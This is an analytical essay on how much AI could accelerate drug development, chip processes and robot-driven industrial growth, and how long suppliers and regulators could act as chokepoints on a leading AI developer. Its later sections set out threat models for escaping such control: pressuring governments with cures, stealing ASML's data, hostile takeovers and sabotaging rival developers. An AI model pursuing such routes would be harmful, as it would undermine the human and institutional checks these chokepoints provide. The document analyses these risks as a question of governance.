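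Amodei has a partial answer to both objections. He expects AI to run the whole research process, including the invention of better tests, whereas earlier tools only sped up single steps. If it worked, this would directly address Scannell's complaint. Researchers can be sure that a new test predicts human results only by comparing it with those results, which normally come from slow trials. But drug companies have records of thousands of past successes and failures, so AI could check many new tests against drugs whose effects are known. This seems the most promising way for AI to reduce failures without waiting years for new data, though it would work less well for diseases that no drug has treated successfully.

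### A laboratory run by GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tested whether AI can manage repeated experiments. They chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using GPT-5 to look for the cheapest way to make a fluorescent test protein.

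GPT-5 chose the ingredients for plates holding 384 tiny reactions, usually 78 mixtures with four copies of each. Software rejected designs that the laboratory could not physically carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on its reasoning and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more per litre.

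People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, corrected solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access and the paper describing the previous record. People also introduced the better DNA and extract in that round, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5.

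Waiting for chemical reactions took only five days of the six-month project, in six rounds of 20 hours. The rest was spent preparing and running 480 plates, fixing problems and obtaining new ingredients. A laboratory with more machines and better logistics might have finished in weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science, and most of the delay in this case had little to do with biology. Animal studies would gain much less, because a tumour in a mouse may take months to respond to treatment however well the laboratory is run.

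### Designing proteins that bind

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Biologists used to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find such binders, but with recent specialised AI models they can test only tens or hundreds. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) examines whether Claude can operate these models without an expert.

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, wrote 16,000 words of general instructions and chose 16 target proteins. Claude researched each target, decided where a binder should attach, installed open-source design software and submitted 30 designs per target, all within 24 to 48 hours. Two contract laboratories made and tested the designs. One target gave no usable measurements. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound. Success ranged from 72 of 90 designs on one target to none of 90 on another.

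OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design protein structures using only reasoning and general-purpose code. Specialised models still turned GPT-6.2's structures into protein sequences and chose which ones to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (about 11 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success on each of five targets. The inventors of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent. In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70 per cent of the new versions bound.

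These rates come from different targets, so they are a poor guide to which system is best. Nvidia reports 63.5 per cent for its own specialised model on one target. The differences also matter less than they appear to. If each design has an independent chance p of binding, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 26 designs at 11 per cent and 10 designs at 27 per cent. A laboratory can test either number in one batch, so the higher rate saves a little money and almost no time. But at either rate, a developer has to buy much less laboratory work than the old searches required.

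None of these experiments tested a drug in people. A molecule that binds to its target may still fail as a medicine because it doesn't change the disease, breaks down too quickly in the blood or provokes the immune system.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib has advanced further in clinical trials than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), began a Phase III trial in July 2026 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In an earlier trial, 71 patients in China took a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but each group had only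 about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. The Phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks.

Insilico Medicine says it usually needs 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate ready for safety testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, a saving of one to three years. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company also decided to skip a second, larger Phase II trial in China, which saves time on the trials. Even so, about three years passed between the first patient's dose in the 12-week trial and the start of Phase III. Treatment took up only a small part of that time, as with the work in Ginkgo's laboratory.

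Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further along, and its owner, Takeda, reported success in two Phase III trials in December 2025. But its designers relied mainly on physics simulations and used machine learning in a supporting role, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Other candidates have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than a placebo on its main measures in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm its early promise.

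Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted results up to 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in 21 of 24 completed Phase I trials, far above the industry average of 52 per cent, but in only 4 of 10 Phase II trials. With so few Phase II trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so it could easily be no better than average. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can safely take, but there is still little evidence that it picks the right biological targets.

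If both rates held and later stages stayed at their averages, 18 per cent of AI-discovered drugs would reach the market (0.875 × 0.40 × 0.578 × 0.906). Companies would then need between five and six candidates per approved drug instead of 13.

### Materials and chip processes

New materials need no trials in people, so AI should be able to develop them faster than drugs. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 predicted new materials in 17 days. It took recipes from the scientific literature, mixed and heated powders, and used X-rays to identify the results. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Its software had analyzed many of the X-ray patterns incorrectly, and many of the materials were probably known compounds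 with their atoms arranged less regularly. Other scientists needed months to check what the robots had made in 17 days. Today's AI models would probably interpret the data better.

Chip-process research matters more for the balance of power, because a developer that mastered it could reduce its suppliers' leverage. Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking tools, tested AI on this kind of research in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). Engineers and algorithms competed in a simulation to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole, and paid a realistic price for each test. The engineers were better at finding roughly the right settings, while the algorithms were much cheaper at the final adjustments. Letting an engineer start and an algorithm finish halved the cost. Unlike current AI models, these algorithms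 had no information about physics or chemistry, so the engineers' early advantage may already have shrunk.

Waiting also limits chipmaking research, but less than it limits medicine. Engineers can test a single etching step in hours or days, but they need finished wafers to learn how many working chips a complete process yields, and those spend roughly three months in the factory. They can therefore complete about four rounds a year, whereas one Phase III trial lasts more than three years on average. So the physical research that would add most to a developer's computing power can speed up more than research to cure diseases.

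### How short could a trial be?

Amodei is right that a better drug needs a smaller trial. By the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

where δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ measures how much patients vary. If a drug's effect is a quarter of the normal variation, the trial needs about 256 patients per group. A drug four times as effective needs 16.

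Trials must also be large enough to detect rare side effects. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one case of a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Some harms take years to appear. Regulators can accept more uncertainty for a fatal disease than for a mild one, so a cure for pancreatic cancer could probably reach patients much sooner than a pill to slow ageing. Amodei admits that ageing research would need reliable early signs of success, because the final result would take decades.

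Better organisation can also shorten trials greatly. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient nine days after its leaders began drafting the plan. Less than three months later, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The trial used simple forms, recruited in almost every large hospital and studied a disease whose outcome was clear within 28 days. The pandemic also gave it plenty of patients and political support, which most trials lack.

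Regulators have been shortening the steps they control.

| Change | Effect on time |
| --- | --- |
| US accelerated approval, since 1992 | Can save years by accepting early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours |
| US priority vouchers, 2025 | Aim to cut some final reviews from 10–12 months to one or two |
| Faster permission to start trials in China, 2025 | Cuts the wait for some innovative drugs from 60 working days to 30 |
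| One main trial instead of two as the US default, 2026 | Saves money and patients, but little time where companies ran both at once |

Cutting the average review from 1.3 years to two months would shorten the 10.5-year process by only about 11 per cent. Accelerated approval saves more time but leaves less certainty that a drug benefits patients. Ian Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than half of the cancer drug uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017 had shown a clinical benefit in follow-up trials within five years.

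Together, these changes could make development nearly four times as fast as the ten-year programme, even for a slow disease whose drug needs a year of treatment in Phase III. An extremely well-organised programme might spend three months on Phase I, six on Phase II, 15 on Phase III including recruitment, and two on review. With 0.4 years of design, that comes to about 2.6 years. This is an optimistic guess, since it assumes that nothing goes wrong and that hospitals can find patients at once. Developing an individual drug ten times as fast looks realistic only for diseases that respond quickly. AI could still bring many more drugs to trial each year, provided hospitals had the staff and patients for them.

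### What regulators and laboratories can withhold

No company can legally sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer cannot move American patients to another country as it might move a data centre. It can hold trials elsewhere, as Insilico Medicine is doing in China, but it still needs approval in each country where it wants to sell the drug.

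Even so, the veto is a weak way to restrain a leading AI developer. Keytruda, a cancer treatment and the best-selling drug of 2024, brought its maker about $29.5 billion that year. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing over several years. A developer with that much at stake elsewhere would probably give up even a very successful drug before it gave up control of how it trains its models. A developer seeking more computing power or better weapons also wouldn't need a drug trial to get them.

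The FDA also faces the same legal limit as the officials who issue air permits for turbines, because American law requires it to judge whether a drug is safe and effective, not how a developer tests its AI. If the FDA refused a good drug for other reasons, patients would suffer much of the harm, and their objections would draw far more public sympathy than a technology company's.

Contract laboratories can refuse work for any lawful reason, but most are easy to replace. Anthropic used two for its protein designs, and many others offer similar services. A large customer can also buy its own laboratory. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo, a drug company that used to hire Ginkgo for research, is now buying an automated laboratory from it. Novo will be able to run experiments there without asking Ginkgo to take on each project.

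Large-scale drug manufacturing is harder to replace. In a 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, 79 per cent of the American biotechnology companies that responded had at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer, and they estimated that switching could take up to eight years. China could use this dependence against the American drug industry, much as it used rare earths against carmakers. Doing so would hurt an AI developer only if the developer relied on selling medicines.

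The chip industry's laboratories have the most leverage over a leading developer. To turn a new chip process into working chips, the developer would need TSMC's development lines, ASML's test machines and both companies' experience, which it could not hire elsewhere. The companies could insist on keeping the results, or refuse to run experiments that would help a customer replace them.

### When the developer has the cure

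A developer that owned an effective cancer cure could put pressure on governments. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2021 that Pfizer, when negotiating COVID-19 vaccine sales, had asked some Latin American governments to pledge state assets, such as embassy buildings and military bases, against future legal costs. Israel secured early doses partly by agreeing to share data on how well the vaccine worked. Pfizer gained legal protection and information from these deals even though it had competitors. An AI developer with the only treatment for a common disease could ask for more, such as land and electricity for data centres.

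Governments have strong defences once a cure exists. International trade rules let them authorise copies of a patented drug without the patent holder's consent, as Brazil did in 2007 with an HIV medicine made by Merck. They can also seize supplies or block exports. In March 2021 Italy stopped a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca vaccine doses to Australia. A pill is usually easy to copy, because chemists can work out its structure. A treatment that depends on a secret manufacturing process, or on AI that adjusts it for each patient, would give the developer more leverage. Poor countries without their own drug factories would be the most vulnerable.

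The promise of cures may influence governments before the cures arrive. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. A developer threatened with a limit on its training runs could argue that more patients would die with every month of delay, and patients' groups might take its side. Officials would find that claim hard to judge. If the developer already had promising drugs waiting for trials, a pause in training would do little to delay them, because hospitals would still need years to test them. The claim would be stronger if better AI were likely to reduce the number of failed trials, but the best evidence on that so far is four successes in ten trials.

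## How fast could AI expand factories, robots and chip plants?

AI could probably speed up manufacturing far more than medicine, because robots don't have to go through clinical trials. Production would grow fastest once machines could build and run more machines without human workers. Researchers call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion. Their estimates suggest that output could double about once a year, but only after several years of slower growth. During those years, a leading developer would depend heavily on factory owners, toolmakers and builders.

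### Why labour limits growth today

If a country doubled its factories tomorrow, it could not find twice as many workers, and the extra machines would stand idle. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

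Factories can make robots, however, so an economy that used robots for all its labour could put nearly everything it produced into growth. Binder imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Nobody can buy such a robot yet. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. Binder's case depends on AI that can do any remote job as well as a person, and he thinks such AI could also control a robot.

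### Binder's input-output calculation

The US government regularly collects data on what each industry buys from every other. Its tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining aluminium smelters use for each dollar of metal. Other tables show the buildings and equipment each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method of analysing an economy with such tables, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. Binder combined the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, with John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand.

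An imaginary economy with only one industry shows how this works. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy, wears out *d* dollars of equipment and needs *k* dollars of equipment in place. If it reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose a is 0.50, d is 0.05 and k is 0.80. The industry then has 45 cents left from each dollar and grows at a continuous rate of 56 per cent a year, so its output doubles in about 15 months. If it made 40 per cent more with its machines by running them for longer, output would double in about 10 months.

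Binder did the same for all the industries at once, replacing each industry's workers with robots and computing. He looked for the highest rate at which the industries could grow together while supplying one another. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, his fuller version of the calculation, shows how that rate changes with the assumptions. "Emergency hours" means running factories as hard as their managers say they could in a national emergency.

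| Assumptions | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Current working hours | About 15 months |
| Current hours, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | Just over two years |
| Emergency hours | About 11 months |
| Emergency hours, with construction delays and costlier mining | About 14 months |
| Machines running every hour of the week, with the same delays and costs | About 9 months |

All these figures assume that the economy reinvests all its output. If people consumed half of it, the economy would double every 20 months, which is still far faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

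Binder writes in his shorter article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not slow growth significantly. The table suggests a significant slowdown, at least at current working hours, but doubling every two years would still be extraordinary. Construction delays matter less in his estimates because he assumes that robots working day and night could put up most buildings within months. He found similar growth rates in data for 18 rich countries. He had no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there.

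Mineral shortages would not stop this growth early, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also refused to burn much more coal and gas, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

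The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves, so its result could easily be too low. It also assumes that the economy already makes the right mix of goods, which it doesn't.

### The slow start

The American economy makes plenty of meals, films and houses but relatively few machine tools, and it would have to change this mix before it could grow at full speed. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the change across 71 broad industries, holding people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity would take longest, because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of expensive equipment to expand.

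| Electricity output compared with today | Years at current working hours | Years at emergency hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures ignore construction delays. With an average delay of half a year, and with people consuming half of output, the emergency figure for the first doubling rises to 4.3 years. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

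China's electricity use doubled in about six years in the early 2000s, with human builders and ordinary machines, so doubling in four years seems possible for a country determined to do it. That pace would be very hard to reach in the United States under present rules because of the long waits for grid connections.

The number of robots would grow from almost none to about 20 million in around four years. Binder expects each to do the work of about four people, because it can work around the clock, so together they would replace about 80 million workers.

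In a simpler version of the model, the initial investment matters little in the long run. If investors put 13 per cent of American output into robot factories each year, total output would double in about five years. If they invested only 0.1 per cent, or roughly $30 billion a year, it would double in about twelve. A large AI developer could afford the smaller sum, provided other companies were willing to sell it the machines.

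### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Binder starts from the point where robots can do everything. In what they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also consider what could happen before and after that point.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People directed by AI | Human workers, with AI watching through phones or other sensors and advising them | One rise of about tenfold |
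| Robot factories | Robots and other machines that can make more of themselves | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that build larger objects | Eventually doubling in days or weeks |

They reach the tenfold figure by multiplying three guesses. AI advice could make the average worker as productive as the best, which they count as a doubling. Better management could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, which produce about three times as much as the average. Office workers displaced by AI could take manual jobs, doubling the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

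A tenfold rise in output seems too high to expect from labour alone. Top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and AI advice would not provide the equipment. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more steel and electricity. In Binder's model, electricity takes about four years to double even with unlimited labour from the first day. AI-directed workers could probably raise output a good deal, especially by running existing factories at night, but a tenfold rise would require years of building.

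Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for robot factories in two ways. One uses figures for American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much equipment as they use. This comparison leaves out the cost of labour, but running the factories day and night would roughly make up for it. Better management by AI could then cut the doubling time to a year or less.

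The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar conclude more cautiously that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years".

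At first, robots might not have to earn the money to build more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that high returns on robots would attract money from the rest of the economy, so the number of robots could grow as fast as factories could make them.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the number of robots would be doubling every three months after four and a half years. The limit of days or weeks comes from biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This stage is the most speculative, because nobody has built anything close to a machine that could multiply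 that fast and also make cars.

### How many robots the world makes now

Production of most kinds of robot is currently growing much more slowly. In a 2026 report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimated that production doubles about every three years on average.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
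| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Companies shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than they made in all of 2025, by any of the three counts in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). One research firm counted 19,100 worldwide and another just over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

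Denain and Rivière warn against projecting this trend forward, because most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. That may be starting to change, since *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports growing use in industry.

Gears will limit humanoid robot production before most other parts do. A robot's motors spin fast but weakly, so each main joint needs a precise gearbox, called a reducer, to turn speed into force. A typical humanoid uses six reducers of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, companies could make only about 500,000 robots a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months from its early 2026 rate, it would reach that limit in early 2028.

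The ceiling will probably rise before then. Making reducers takes far less precision than making chips and requires no cleanrooms, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in them. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think it might reach 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The higher figures are broadly consistent with Binder's 20 million robots after four years. But the report assumes that people run the expansion, and better AI might speed it up.

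War production offers some support for these figures. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 a year during it. The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to develop, even with government money and wartime urgency.

### How long chip plants take

Robots also need computing power. Binder estimates that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could replace about 130 full-time workers. At that rate, Nvidia's production for 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s, could replace about 370 million workers, and Huawei's could replace about 14 million. But Binder's figure relies on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and plausible estimates of that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, Nvidia's chips could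 replace fewer than 4 million workers, and the output of chip plants would limit how fast everything else could expand.

Chip plants take much longer to build than robot factories. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. TSMC's recent plants have taken two to five years.

| TSMC plant | Construction began | Volume production | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
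| Tainan, Taiwan (5-nanometre) | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | A little over two years |
| Kaohsiung, Taiwan (2-nanometre) | 2022 | Late 2025 | About three years |
| Arizona, first plant | 2021 | Late 2024 | About three and a half years |
| Arizona, second plant | 2022 | Planned for late 2027 | About five years |

Some of the delay in Arizona was TSMC's choice. It once planned to start production at the second plant in 2028, then moved to an earlier date when demand for AI chips grew. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment was due to start arriving there in the last quarter of 2026, with a third plant to follow in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but has given no date for production. The company does not lack money or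 ambition. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports that it raised its planned investment for 2026 to as much as $64 billion.

If demand for chips doubled every year and each plant took three years to build, TSMC would have to build for a market eight times the current size, with seven plants under construction for every one in operation. It would also need lithography machines for those plants, and ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024.

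When readers of Binder's calculation raised this problem, he replied that chips are a small part of all the equipment an economy needs, and that chipmakers could make up for long construction times by starting more plants at once. He also acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail, and that one of his broader industries could hide a chip bottleneck. This seems a serious gap, because his transition model puts lithography machines in the same industry as tractors. The model can expand that industry quickly, but a tractor factory can't start making EUV machines.

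### What if some tasks can't be automated?

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think growth will speed up much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of essential tasks, in which the weakest links limit the total. They use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so extra output from one task is a poor substitute for another. If a share s of the economy becomes infinitely productive, total output is multiplied by

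(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, but making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. If AI automated 95 per cent of tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks.

Binder is much more optimistic about this problem. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. The results differ largely because the formula omits these freed workers. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output in Jones and Tonetti's model could rise by up to 20 times more than the formula gives. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes just over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

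How well this reply works depends on which tasks are left for people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten and comforting a patient with dementia, which don't limit the number of robots a country can build. Binder's argument is weaker for specialised industrial work. Former office workers could soon learn to load trucks, but they could not quickly replace the engineers who keep an EUV machine running.

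Another difference is that Jones and Tonetti forecast income, while Binder forecasts physical output. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Robots and drones could likewise become extremely plentiful and cheap while incomes rose only modestly. The number of robots and drones matters more than income to a developer seeking power, or to a government trying to restrain one.

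If AI continues the pattern of past automation, Jones and Tonetti expect incomes in 2060 to be only 13 per cent above the existing trend. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10 per cent a year by 2040 and explode before 2060, provided no task permanently needed people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, when companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't treat AI workers separately, though companies can multiply them much faster than people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent growth by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner.

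Physical work might also be much harder to automate than office work. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over a cognitive task after about 12 years and a physical one after 92. The example uses invented computing requirements and assumes that the world's computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, AI would take over the two tasks after about 3 and 27 years. Even then, if physical work needs that much more computing, Binder's growth could begin long after AI had transformed office work.

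### Machine tools, regulation and slow adoption

Binder accepts that the tools for making machines would be scarce at first. Investors would bid against one another for machine tools and construction crews, and the prices of physical goods would rise. More people might work in factories during this boom. Existing makers of machine tools would have a strong bargaining position, and China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools.

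A shortage of machine tools would end sooner than a chip shortage, because many companies in several countries make machine tools and can use their own products to make more. But for the first few years, a developer in a hurry would have to pay almost any price or accept conditions.

Binder expects regulation to slow robots down without stopping them, because companies would build in the next American state if one banned them, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that allowed them. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, also discusses why competition makes such restraint unstable. This argument depends on robot factories being easy to move, which may be true of assembly plants. But chip plants need thousands of trained staff and nearby suppliers, so a few governments could slow their expansion considerably.

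He also argues that slow adoption matters little. Nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years while companies learn to use it would be "a rounding error". That is reasonable for estimating the date of an industrial explosion, but those years matter a great deal for suppliers' leverage, because they may be the only time when a developer has very capable AI and still depends on other people's factories.

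### Who would own the growth?

A robot that does $260,000 of work a year would earn a large profit, because on Binder's assumptions its body costs $30,000 and renting the computing to run it would cost roughly $5,000 a year. That profit would go to whoever controlled the scarcest part of the robot.

A developer with the only AI good enough to run the robot could take most of the surplus through its fees. If several developers offered similar AI, competition would push those fees down towards the cost of computing. Robot makers would then gain the most while robots were scarce, and customers would gain once robots were plentiful. Leading developers now compete strongly, so factory owners would probably do well early on.

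Chinese companies own most of the factories that make humanoid robots, and they made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that AgiBot alone shipped 9,700 and earned about $300 million. These companies are small compared with the leading AI developers, but the Chinese government would probably not let an American developer buy them.

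China can also build faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China, if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose an American developer created AI good enough for factory work and Chinese developers matched it seven months later, their average delay since 2023. New Chinese factories could open 13 to 16 months after the American breakthrough, well before new American ones. American companies could narrow the gap by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

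Forethought likewise expects industrial growth to favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules. In its conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build the most capable AI but win the race for industrial dominance. China's main weakness in the industrial race would be its shortage of advanced chips, especially if robots need more computing power than Binder assumes.

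A developer could try to own the factories itself, and Elon Musk's companies have gone furthest toward this. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, is linked through Musk to the Terafab chip project. But Musk may need an established chipmaker. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that in October TSMC was considering working with Terafab.

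Money is a smaller obstacle for a leading AI developer than lack of experience. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona is $265 billion, about a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. But a developer that spent as much on its own chip plants would probably wait at least three years for the first chips, and would have to buy its machines from the same suppliers as TSMC. It could start assembling robots much sooner by converting a car plant and buying parts, many of them from China.

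Workers would gain bargaining power at first and then lose it. While people still had to carry out AI's instructions, a strike by electricians or construction crews could delay a developer's expansion by months. Once robots could do those jobs, neither the developer nor its government would need the workers' cooperation. Binder compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens, since it would no longer depend on them as taxpayers or soldiers.

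## How long would the chokepoints last?

A chokepoint lasts until the developer can get the same thing elsewhere, or until refusing to supply it would do the holder too much harm. A developer could end one by buying what it needs to build replacements, owning the factories, making suppliers depend on its AI, or creating machines that need no human help. Most of these routes would take years at today's pace, and forecasters disagree about how much very capable AI would shorten that time.

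### Buying a robot economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, argues that a company with far better AI than anyone else could overcome the chokepoints through trade. It would sell popular products and spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour, which it would use to build advanced industrial machines. It would keep these machines and use them to build more, until it had enough that it no longer needed to trade. Its suppliers would be left with money that bought little, because the company would own the most valuable technology and could refuse to sell it.

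Each supplier would have reason to sell to the company. A steelmaker that refused would lose the order to another steelmaker without slowing the company down. Kokotajlo thinks that too many firms make robots, materials and ordinary goods for them to organise a refusal, and laws against boycotts would make it even harder.

ASML would be an especially hard chokepoint to get around. Davidson, who debated the argument with Kokotajlo, suggests that if a developer's AI helped ASML design a better EUV machine, ASML might get a large share of the profit, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best developer instead. Kokotajlo accepts that ASML comes closer than almost any other company to having a monopoly against the developer. But he thinks the developer could steal ASML's data, buy the company or hire away its staff. He thinks it could also pay ASML's suppliers to work with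 it instead, and build its own machines in under six months.

Davidson doubts this. ASML keeps important data on computers with no internet connection, and much of its knowledge is in people's heads. Its factories also contain equipment that took its suppliers many years to make, and a newcomer would have to buy its own. A hostile takeover would be difficult too, since an independent foundation can buy enough ASML shares to block one, and the Dutch government can veto purchases of sensitive technology companies.

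Six months seems far too short to copy the machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project would take human engineers 12 years: six for design and analysis, three for building and testing, and three waiting for parts such as mirrors. If AI made the design work 20 times as fast, the building and testing three times as fast, and the delivery of parts twice as fast, the project would still take 2.8 years (6/20 + 3/3 + 3/2). To finish in six months with design sped up that much, the developer would have to fit the building, testing and waiting into about ten weeks.

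ASML's bargaining power depends on another developer catching up soon. If the leader kept everyone else behind for years, perhaps by sabotaging their work, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. Davidson considers this the strongest point in Kokotajlo's favour.

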